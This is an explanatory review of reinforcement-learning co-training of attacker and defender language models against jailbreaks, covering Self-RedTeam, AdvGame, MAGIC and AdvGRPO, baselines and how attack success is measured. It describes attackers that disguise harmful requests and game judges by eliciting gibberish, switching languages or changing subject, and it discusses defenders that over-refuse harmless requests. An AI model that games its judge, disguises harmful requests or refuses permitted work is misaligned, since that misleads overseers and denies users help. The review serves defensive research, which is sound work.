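# Reinforcement learning for adversarial defence: gains over static training and how they are measured

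## What is being compared: static and adaptive defences

Adversarial defence aims to keep a machine learning model working properly when someone picks its inputs to make it fail. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture they had labelled correctly after an attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail in other ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) separate the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

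Adversarial training is a common defence that exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. The attacks can come from a fixed collection or from an attacker that changes as the model changes. Recent work on language models often uses reinforcement learning to train both a changing attacker and its target, and reports that the target ends up harder to attack than a model with a "static" defence. The significance of that result depends on which static defence was used, because "static" can mean at least four different things.

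### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The usual formula comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta;\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the sum averages over all the images. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and the loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes; in these experiments, no pixel's value could change by more than a fixed amount. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that hurts this network most, and in the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the parameters until even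 that change does little harm. Changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ are not covered, so training could solve the problem perfectly and still leave the network vulnerable to another type of attack.

Nobody can solve either half exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner half by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they took seven such steps per image and then trained the network on the altered images. Each time an image was reused, the search began from a new random point and used the network's current weights.

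So adversarial training is not static by nature. In its standard image form the search procedure stays fixed, but the attacks themselves are always new and always aimed at the current model. That alone does not guarantee much. When Mądry and colleagues allowed large changes but replaced the repeated search with a single step, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images this produced and showed no robustness to the stronger search. (A related trap is gradient masking, where the network misleads the search although inputs that fool it still exist.)

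### Why text pushed training towards stored attacks

The formula also applies to language models. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let $x$ be a prompt and $\delta$ a string of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, added to its end. The inner maximum is harder to find than it is for images, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can. Finding it means searching over combinations of tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the string.

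By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG, the best-known automated search of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce one 20-token suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, for which one to five gradient computations can be enough. Repeating the text search for every example at every training step was therefore infeasible.

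Attacks can be collected once and used to train any number of models, which avoids searching for new attacks each time. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a dataset of 262,000 examples, with adversarial prompts built from tactics found in real users' conversations, and uses it for ordinary fine-tuning. But Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not adapt to the worst attack on the particular model being trained.

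Other methods kept the search but reduced the computation it needs. The R2D2 method in *HarmBench* (2024) maintains a pool of 180 attacks and refreshes eight of them per training step, with five steps of GCG each time. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, though the method helped less against attacks unlike GCG. R2D2 still needs over 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters, according to *MixAT* (2025). Xhonneux and colleagues instead attack the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each token. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the kind of search used on images works again, and the whole training run needs 299 times less computation than R2D2, though the resulting attack need not correspond to any text a person could type.

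Stored attacks nevertheless remained the norm. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, still describe a fixed dataset as the standard approach to safety training. Using a second language model as the attacker greatly reduced the computation needed for each new attack. Once trained, the attacker can produce one by generating a single prompt instead of making a quarter of a million queries. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, report that generating attacks during training took roughly 44 to 48% more time than training on stored ones.

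### What reinforcement learning adds

A policy, in this field, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the action is a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the policy is the model itself, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts that come with answers already written and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

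which makes the given answer more probable. For a harmful prompt that answer might be a stock refusal.

Reinforcement learning supplies no answer. The model writes its own responses, some other program scores them, and the score is the reward. A policy gradient method then shifts the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The advantage $A$ records how much better a response did than expected, so better-than-usual responses become more likely and worse ones less so. Practical versions also limit the size of each update and often penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. In the variant called GRPO, which Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use, "expected" means the average over a group of responses to the same prompt:

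$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of one response, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose the model answers one attack four times, safely three times (reward 1) and unsafely once (reward −1). The safe responses each get an advantage of about 0.58 and the unsafe one about −1.73. If all four are safe, or all four are unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the attack. This is much of the reason for using an attacker that changes, because as the defender learns to beat a fixed collection of attacks, fewer of them provide any training signal.

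It also shows that reinforcement learning and adaptive attacks are separate choices. A model can use reinforcement learning on a fixed list of attacks, generating new responses to the same attacks throughout training.

### Four static baselines

The table lists the comparison defences that papers call or treat as static. Co-training here means training the attacker and defender in the same run, with each responding to the other.

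| Static baseline | Attacks in its training | What a gap to the co-trained defence reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None beyond the developer's own safety training | All of the added training, whatever its kind |
| Supervised training on fixed attacks | A stored list with stored answers | The learning method and the supply of attacks together |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | A stored list, with rewards for the model's own answers | Fresh attacks and a learning attacker together |
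| Reinforcement learning against a frozen attacker | New attacks from a model that does not learn | The attacker's learning alone, if everything else matches |

Baseline names don't reliably indicate whether a defence is static or adaptive. Liu and colleagues' "Defender-only" baseline learns by reinforcement from stored attacks, but Wen and colleagues use the same label for a defender facing a frozen attacker that keeps rewriting prompts. Wen and colleagues also have a "No-Game" baseline, trained by reinforcement learning on undisguised harmful requests. The "Static-AT" baseline in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps its attacker's parameters fixed, but the attacker writes new tasks throughout training.

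The choice of baseline can change the size of the reported gain several times over. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use software tools safely. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the original model and 31.0% against the model trained with a frozen attacker. Letting the attacker learn lowered the rate to 22.9%, and giving more weight to tasks where the defender's results varied lowered it to 17.8%. One could truthfully report a gain of 31 points (the full system over the original model), 13 points (the full system over training with a frozen attacker) or 8 points (a learning attacker over a frozen one). Only the last comparison measures what the attacker's learning contributed.

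Some training procedures fall between static and adaptive. Paulus and colleagues describe a common one in which developers train an attacker, use its prompts to train the defender, and then repeat. The attacks are fixed within a round and adapt between rounds, so whether the procedure counts as static depends partly on how long the rounds are.

### Adapting in training and adapting after release

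"Adaptive defence" has a second ambiguity, because it can describe how developers trained a defender or how the defender behaves in use. In the systems of Liu, Wen, Paulus and Wang, the defender adapts to an attacker model during training, but its parameters stop changing when training ends. Real attackers can then study the finished defender for as long as they like without it adapting to them.

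A defence can keep changing after release only if a person or process continues to find new attacks and update it. Usually this means patching, where developers learn of a successful exploit and retrain the model. Liu and colleagues present co-training as an alternative to this cycle, in which the defender is always behind. But once released, a co-trained model enters the same cycle, though presumably from a better starting position.

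Some work tries to carry attack knowledge beyond a single model. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a library of attack skills and a bank of concrete prompts, both stored outside the defended model. The bank grows as the attacker generates new prompts over four rounds of training. Developers could in principle keep extending such a store after release, but growth during training does not show how well a deployed system would keep up with new attacks.

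### The measurements

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. For images, the main limit is how much the attacker may change the image. Jain and colleagues argue that a limit of this kind makes little sense for prompts, since no person inspects them, and propose limiting the number of model evaluations instead. Nasr and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can see everything inside the model, only its output probabilities, or only the text it returns. A defence that holds against attackers who see only the text may fail against those who can see inside the model.

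The attack success rate (ASR) sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that it is usually the share of attack *goals* met, and that papers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

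$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that was later re-examined. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. That is the judge: a person, a classifier or another language model. In reinforcement learning a judge often supplies the reward as well. Suppose a judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. If the true rate for single attempts is $\alpha$, the expected measurement is

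$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge still scores one model at 46% and the other at 60%, because its errors lower the first model's score and raise the second's. A fair comparison needs the same judge on both sides, but this example shows that using the same judge is not enough.

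A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a safety figure should be reported with benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The most informative requests for measuring this are those that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Linux process. When Liu and colleagues tested a rival method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B, it removed nearly all harmful responses, but compliance on one set of harmless prompts fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

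If a defence lowers the ASR from $a$ to $b$, the absolute reduction is $a-b$, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is $(a-b)/a$. Suppose one defence lowers the ASR from 2% to 1% and another lowers it from 80% to 40%. Both achieve a 50% relative reduction, but over a thousand attacks the first stops 10 more than before and the second stops 400 more. The relative reduction alone therefore doesn't show how high the ASR was before the defence or how high it remains. It is still useful for measuring attacker effort. If attempts are independent and equally likely to work, halving the ASR doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed, from 50 to 100 in the first case and from 1.25 to 2.5 in the second.

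Liu and colleagues report relative gains. For their 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they count a fall from 2.2% to zero on one benchmark as a 100% improvement, and a fall from 74.2% to 37.2% on another as a 49.8% improvement. Their average improvement of 44.7% for this model is the mean of nine such percentages, so the 2.2-point fall counts for twice as much as the 37-point fall.

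## How an attacker and a defender are trained together

Co-training repeats a short game in which an attacker rewrites a request, a defender replies, and a judge labels the result. A program then turns the labels into rewards that update both the attacker and the defender. This section follows Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, in detail because three other groups adopted its loop and changed the parts they thought were wrong. Their systems are AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues; MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues; and the newest, AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

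### One training step in Self-RedTeam

Each training step begins with a batch of seeds, which are undisguised requests. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless, from WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*. The harmless seeds resemble the harmful ones in form. For instance, one harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is a request for a program that reads public ones.

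Half the harmful seeds and half the harmless ones go straight to the defender, so that it also trains on ordinary wording. The attacker rewrites the rest. It should make harmful seeds harder to recognise without changing their purpose, and make harmless seeds look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The attacker and defender are the same model with the same parameters, and only the prompt determines which role it plays.

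Before writing the new request, the attacker reasons in a separate block. The training program removes that block and passes only the request to the defender. The defender also reasons in private before replying, and the judge sees only the reply. Neither role reads the other's reasoning, so the attacker can plan how to disguise the request without revealing the plan.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters. It answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Two rewards follow from the answers. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $r$ for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the negative of both. (Liu and colleagues give the sizes only as symbols.)

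| Request, as judged | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $+h+r$ | $-h-r$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $+h-r$ | $-h+r$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-r$ | $+h+r$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $+h+r$ | $-h-r$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $+h-r$ | $-h+r$ |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | $-h+r$ | $+h-r$ |

The top three rows show why the game needs harmless seeds. If every request were harmful, the defender could always earn the maximum by refusing everything. When some requests are harmless, that strategy loses $2r$ on each of them. The attacker also has a reason to look for harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses.

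The rewards include two more terms. Both roles gain or lose a fixed amount depending on whether they keep reasoning and answer in their proper places. The attacker also gains or loses depending on whether its rewrite keeps the seed's harmful or harmless label. Without this check, an attacker that did better with one kind of request could turn every seed into that kind, removing the balance that protects against blanket refusal. However, the check compares only labels, so a rewrite that moved to a different harmful subject could still pass.

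Then comes the update. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, a policy gradient method that needs only one reply per prompt. For the token at position $t$ of a text with reward $R$, the advantage is

$$A_t = R-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}.$$

The sum measures how far the model's choices from that token onwards have drifted from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$, here 0.01, sets how heavily the drift is penalised. The program then subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical, and a small example suggests why. Suppose the defender wins three games out of four, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the attacker gets −1, −1, −1 and 1. The eight rewards average zero, so pooling them would make most of what the model wrote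 as defender more likely and most of what it wrote as attacker less likely, whatever its quality. Within the attacker's own role, the one success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the attack that worked stands out.

Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from a win rate of 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore add a supervised loss, computed alongside the reinforcement learning loss at each update. It uses 30,000 harmless prompts, each paired with the original model's answer and reasoning that the model wrote afterwards to fit that answer. This moved the model back towards its original way of responding and raised the win rate to 38.1%. But it also made the model more vulnerable to disguised harmful requests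 from WildJailbreak, which succeeded 37.2% of the time with the added loss and 27.2% without it.

It is less clear whether the hidden reasoning helps. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 85.2% to 52.8%. Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Qwen2.5 7B, where making the defender reason reduced its compliance with harmless requests, so in MAGIC only the attacker reasons. In AdvGame, the attacker did slightly better without hidden reasoning. These studies used different models and rewards, and hidden reasoning probably needs to be tuned for each model.

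The table below sets out how the other three systems depart from this loop.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, in both roles | Two | Two | Two |
| Attacker's preparation | None | None, though its Llama attacker has had its refusals removed | Supervised training on example rewrites | Reinforcement learning against a fixed defender |
| Order of updates | Both roles together | Both models together | 15 steps each in turn | 10 steps each in turn |
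| Judge's output | Yes-or-no labels | Which of two is better | Labels | Scores from 0 to 1 |
| Attacker's main goal | Negative of the defender's | Defender's goals, swapped between seed types | Negative of the defender's | A high score for harmful replies |
| Harmless seeds | Half rewritten | Rewritten | Rewritten | Sent unchanged |
| Check on intent | Reward for keeping the label | Unfaithful rewrites lose | None in the reward | Part of a score for the prompt |

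### One model or two

Liu and colleagues used a single model for both roles, partly to save memory and partly so that the model could find and correct its own blind spots, which an outside attacker might not share. Paulus and colleagues think this is a mistake for safety training. They argue that shared parameters can entangle the two objectives and may leave the attacker too safe to be useful, and that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is an unsafe defender. Wen and colleagues similarly object to "gradient conflicts", in which the two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

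The best evidence on this comes from Liu and colleagues' appendix. Their co-trained Llama attacker refused to rewrite the seed in 25.3% of sampled cases, while the three Qwen attackers refused in at most 0.11%. They attribute this to Llama's known tendency to over-refuse. They also trained a version of Llama whose refusals had already been removed, and its attacker refused 7.2% of the time. They interpret the lower rate as a partial cure, but these refusals could equally be a sign of leakage. Before training, that model gave safe replies to only 1.4% of plainly harmful prompts on one benchmark, so its later refusals as attacker very likely came from what it had learned as defender.

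A single model trained in both roles can still act as an attacker after release, so Liu and colleagues also recommend extra safeguards on their released models. A developer who trains the two roles as separate models can keep the attacker private.

Separate models need more hardware. A Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four H200 processors, while an AdvGame run used sixteen for up to 48 hours. Only part of that difference comes from the second model, because AdvGame also generates more text per seed and uses a much larger judge. For Qwen, where refusals hardly ever spread to the attacker, the case against sharing parameters is still mostly theoretical. AdvGame's ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, do not include a version with shared parameters.

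### What the attacker should be rewarded for

Self-RedTeam treats the judge's labels as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy. In AdvGame, a good reply to a harmful seed is a deflection, which engages with the user and offers safe, related information without giving what was asked. Their judge scores a flat refusal lower. A good reply to a harmless seed is direct and helpful. An attacker rewarded for the opposite of these replies could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. The defender would then train against nonsense instead of deception.

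AdvGame addresses this by swapping the two goals. The attacker is now rewarded when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. Gibberish earns no reward in either case. To win, the attacker has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless request as harmful.

The objection applies partly to Self-RedTeam. In the reward table above, gibberish in reply to a harmful request would count as a harmless answer. This gives the attacker $2r$ more than a refusal would, so it has some incentive to cause confusion, but a harmful answer gives it another $2h$. The problem is worse with graded judgements of the kind AdvGame uses, where nonsense can be graded as the worst possible deflection. Paulus and colleagues report no run with negated goals, so it is unknown how often an attacker would settle for eliciting gibberish.

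None of the four systems is exactly zero-sum, so the disagreement over zero-sum rewards is smaller than it seems. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC add reward terms for format, and AdvGRPO scores its attacker separately on the quality of its prompts. The theoretical guarantees apply to an idealised game without these additions.

AdvGame needs a stricter check on intent than Self-RedTeam does, because its judge reads the seed and the reply but never the rewritten request. Paulus and colleagues hid the rewrite so that the attacker could not use it to manipulate the judge, but hiding it opens another loophole. If the attacker turns a harmless question about cooking into one about gardening and the defender answers helpfully, the judge compares the gardening answer with the cooking question and classifies the answer as a deflection. AdvGame therefore judges separately whether each rewrite is faithful to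 its seed. An unfaithful rewrite automatically loses to a faithful one, and the defender does not train on it.

MAGIC has no such term, though its instructions ask the attacker to stay on topic. Its refusal reward depends on the label of the original seed, and Wen and colleagues give the sizes: 1.0 for harm, 0.5 for refusal and 0.5 for the attacker's format. With those numbers one can work out what the attacker earns from a harmful seed:

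- If the defender gives a harmful answer, the attacker gets $1.0+0.5+0.5=2.0$.
- If the defender refuses, it gets $-1.0-0.5+0.5=-1.0$.
- If the attacker has turned the seed into an innocent question and the defender answers it harmlessly, it gets $-1.0+0.5+0.5=0$.

The attacker therefore earns more reward for changing the subject than for an on-topic attack that fails. The defender also loses refusal reward when it answers the resulting harmless question. A penalty for drifting from the starting model might discourage this, but MAGIC sets that penalty to zero. The attacker's early training on faithful rewrites may be enough to keep it on topic, but the reward does not ensure this.

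AdvGRPO scores each attack prompt for faithfulness, coherence and use of the assigned strategy. It also applies a few fixed rules to catch tricks that language-model judges can miss. The prompt score drops to zero if the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself. The defender's reward drops to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request come from a non-Latin alphabet, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the scorer.

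### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

Paulus and colleagues also distrust the judge's scores. When a language model grades a single reply, its scores vary between contexts, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. The researchers find the same judge more reliable when it compares two replies and picks the better one.

In each AdvGame training step, the attacker therefore rewrites each seed twice, and the defender writes two replies to each faithful rewrite. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, which gives the defender its training data. The judge then uses the attacker's goals to compare the two rewrites by the better reply each one received. Because this comparison uses the better replies, the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender.

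The update is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a reply $y$ to prompt $x$, let $d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive if training has made that reply more likely. If $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ the losing one, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,[d(y_w)-d(y_l)]}\right),$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two. The loss falls when the model makes the winner more likely, and the loser less likely, than the original model did. The attacker has the same loss, with rewrites in place of replies. No numerical reward appears anywhere in it.

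A loss of this kind also works on text that a slightly different model wrote, and AdvGame makes use of that. Its rewrites and replies come from a running average of each model's weights,

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta,$$

and not from the latest weights $\theta$. Each side thus faces an opponent that changes smoothly instead of jumping about with every update. The averaged models are also the ones that Paulus and colleagues keep at the end.

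Their ablations on Qwen2.5 7B support both choices. Training on single scores produced higher rewards but a less safe and less capable defender, as one would expect if the models had learned to exploit the judge. Using a smaller judge led to the same pattern of inflated rewards. Generating text from the latest weights made the defender less safe than using the averaged weights. Paulus and colleagues do not generalise from these results, and they acknowledge that a better-designed reward might also fix the scoring problem.

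### Why a weak attacker stops teaching

MAGIC and AdvGRPO keep numerical rewards and update with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. Take four replies to one attack, two safe and two unsafe, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.25+0.25+0.25}{4}}=0.5.$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by $s$ gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the two safe replies more likely and the two unsafe ones less likely, weighting all four equally.

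If all four replies earn the same reward, as happens when the attack is weak, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, so the defender learns nothing from those replies.

Ties become common quickly. If the defender handles an attack safely with probability $q$ each time, the chance that four replies differ at all is

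$$1-q^4-(1-q)^4.$$

At $q=0.5$ that is 87.5%, but it falls to 18.5% at $q=0.95$ and 3.9% at $q=0.99$. A defender that nearly always wins therefore gets almost no training signal from its games unless the attacker finds a new attack.

Graded scores avoid exact ties but can exaggerate tiny differences. Rewards of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 also produce advantages of almost +1, +1, −1 and −1, because the formula divides by a tiny standard deviation. When the replies no longer really differ in quality, small inconsistencies in the judge's scores can determine the advantages. Self-RedTeam avoids ties within a group because it samples one reply per prompt and normalises over the whole batch, but its training signal still becomes sparse when the defender wins nearly every game. If the defender wins 98 games in 100 at rewards of 1 and −1, each win gets an advantage of 0.14 and each loss −7, so almost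 everything it learns depends on two games.

The attacker also has this problem, because when all four rewrites in a group fail, it can't learn which came closest to working. As a result, when Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models without preparation, the defender came to dominate, since rejecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

Wen and colleagues first train their attacker on examples, because an ordinary Llama model mostly refused to rewrite harmful requests. They took 8,800 rewritten requests from an existing benchmark, covering 440 base requests in 20 styles, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasoning that might lead from each original to its rewrite. Another model disguised 20,000 harmless requests. After supervised training on this material, the attacker takes turns training with the defender. The defender trains for 15 steps while the attacker stays frozen,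 and then they swap roles. In the defender's turn, the attacker writes one attack per seed request and the defender writes four replies to it. In the attacker's turn, the attacker writes four rewrites of each seed request and the defender answers each once. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks found during this stage are highly sensitive to the early training and to the attacker model's capacity.

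AdvGRPO trains its attacker in stages with reinforcement learning. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the one it will later face, and learns to write single-message attacks. A further stage can teach it to attack over several messages, where it sees the defender's last reply and receives a separate reward at each turn. For co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues pair a single-message attacker with a fresh Qwen2.5 7B defender and alternate between updating each for ten steps. The rewards favour the attacker at first, which gives the defender something to learn from.

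In the defender's phase, some of the seeds are harmless. The defender receives these unaltered and is rewarded for helpfulness, which is enough to punish blanket refusal. But the AdvGRPO attacker never learns to make harmless requests look like attacks, so the defender gets less practice with such requests than it would in the other three systems.

### Keeping several rewards in balance

AdvGRPO's attacker has at least two rewards, one for the harm in the defender's reply and one for the quality of the prompt. Adding them before applying GRPO would let the more variable one dominate. Suppose four attacks score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for harm and 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for quality. The sums are 1.6, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The advantages are then about 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, so quality has hardly any influence on them.

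Bullwinkel and colleagues instead use GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. Harm then contributes +1, +1, −1 and −1, and quality contributes +1, −1, +1 and −1. With equal weights the totals are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and a second normalisation then rescales them across the whole batch. A successful but poorly written attack now scores the same as a well-written attack that fails. This may give quality too much influence, which is why each reward has an adjustable weight. For the defender, each group of replies has only one kind of reward (safety on harmful seeds and helpfulness on harmless ones), so separate normalisation mainly stops one kind of seed from outweighing the other.

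### Is GRPO stable enough for this?

When Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO, rewards fluctuated sharply and ended lower than with DPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO co-training was stable, and Wen and colleagues also used GRPO to train both sides. These results conflict less than they appear to.

The AdvGame version of GRPO may have been at a disadvantage. Paulus and colleagues list weight averaging in the settings for all their variants, including GRPO, but their appendix shows that GRPO did better on safety without it. That makes sense, because GRPO estimates how to improve the current model from text that the current model wrote, and an averaged model's text is slightly out of date. DPO is more tolerant of this, so the averaging that stabilised DPO seems to have hurt GRPO. Paulus and colleagues say that better settings or rewards might improve GRPO's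 performance.

The two papers also use "stable" to refer to different measurements. Paulus and colleagues looked at swings in both players' rewards during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely mainly on the defender's helpfulness on harmless prompts, which stayed high in every run, including runs without separate normalisation, without the attacker's preparation, or with the two models alternating at every step. Safety was less steady. Across three random seeds, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points with the full method and 16.9 points without the attacker's preparation, so a single run without that preparation could have looked like a success or a failure.

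So GRPO can work in this setting, even though it failed in AdvGame. None of the features that Bullwinkel and colleagues removed explains the difference on its own. Their judge, their rewards and their use of small add-on weights instead of full retraining remain possible explanations.

### When the attacker keeps repeating itself

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow what a model writes. If one kind of attack works early on, the update makes the attacker use it more often, so it earns more reward, and the attacker all but stops trying alternatives. Eventually all the attacks in a group use the same tactic, and comparing them can only show which version of that tactic works best. A defender trained on these attacks may become very good at stopping only that tactic.

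Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing their self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each to one of 35 known tactics. If a share $p_k$ of the attacks uses tactic $k$, the entropy of the mix is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of tactics. It equals five, for example, when attacks spread evenly over five tactics. The attacker with a fixed opponent used a single tactic in 86.3% of cases, for an effective number of 1.9. With self-play the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%, and the effective number was 4.6. By a separate measure, based on how far apart the attacks lie in meaning, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse. The attacker with a fixed opponent also drifted back to the same few subjects whatever seed it had, which a check on labels alone would not prevent.

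Liu and colleagues' explanation is that each tactic stops working as the defender changes, so the attacker has to find new ones. The evidence for more diverse tactics is fairly good, though the gap is smaller on harmless seeds, at about 4.9 effective tactics against 3.3. Their claim that self-play also finds more *novel* attacks is weaker. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. The main text reports a perplexity of 24.7 for self-play attacks and 8.6 for attacks trained against a fixed defender, but the appendix gives 8.6 as the figure for the original model before any attack training. The comparison therefore shows that training changed the attacks, but not whether the changing defender contributed.

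AdvGRPO is also a problem for the explanation. Its defender changes during training too, yet Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker tends to collapse onto a narrow set of framings. A changing defender evidently isn't enough to keep the attacks varied. Perhaps the defender learns too slowly to make the attacker's favourite tactic fail, or the attacker narrowed so much while training alone that it has no other tactics to try. The seed requests may matter too, since Self-RedTeam's attacker has to disguise both harmful and harmless requests, while AdvGRPO's works only on harmful ones. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

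Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two existing methods for making attacks more diverse, both of which work on individual tokens. A bonus for less predictable wording raised diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept token choices varied, but the same strategy still dominated. An attacker can word one strategy in many ways, so varied wording is weak evidence of varied strategies. They suggest rewarding attacks that differ in strategy from others in the same group, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, or adding jailbreaks from outside sources, but they have not tested these ideas. They also suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains why their defender remained weak against a set of jailbreaks unlike those it trained on.

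Wen and colleagues point out that a diverse attacker isn't necessarily an effective one. If all of its varied attacks fail, the defender still receives four equal rewards. Wen and colleagues therefore measure progress by results rather than variety. They saved attackers and defenders at several stages of training and played them against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender then caught up, and new attacks became harder to find until the game settled.

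## What game theory guarantees

Wen and colleagues describe the point where their game settled as an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Under certain assumptions, a defender at such an equilibrium is safe against every prompt, including ones nobody has thought of yet. No benchmark could establish that, so the guarantee depends on how far the assumptions hold for real language models.

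### Safety at a Nash equilibrium

Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their game, in which the judge gives each prompt $y_A$ and reply $y_D$ a single score $r(y_A,y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores zero or more. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right].$$

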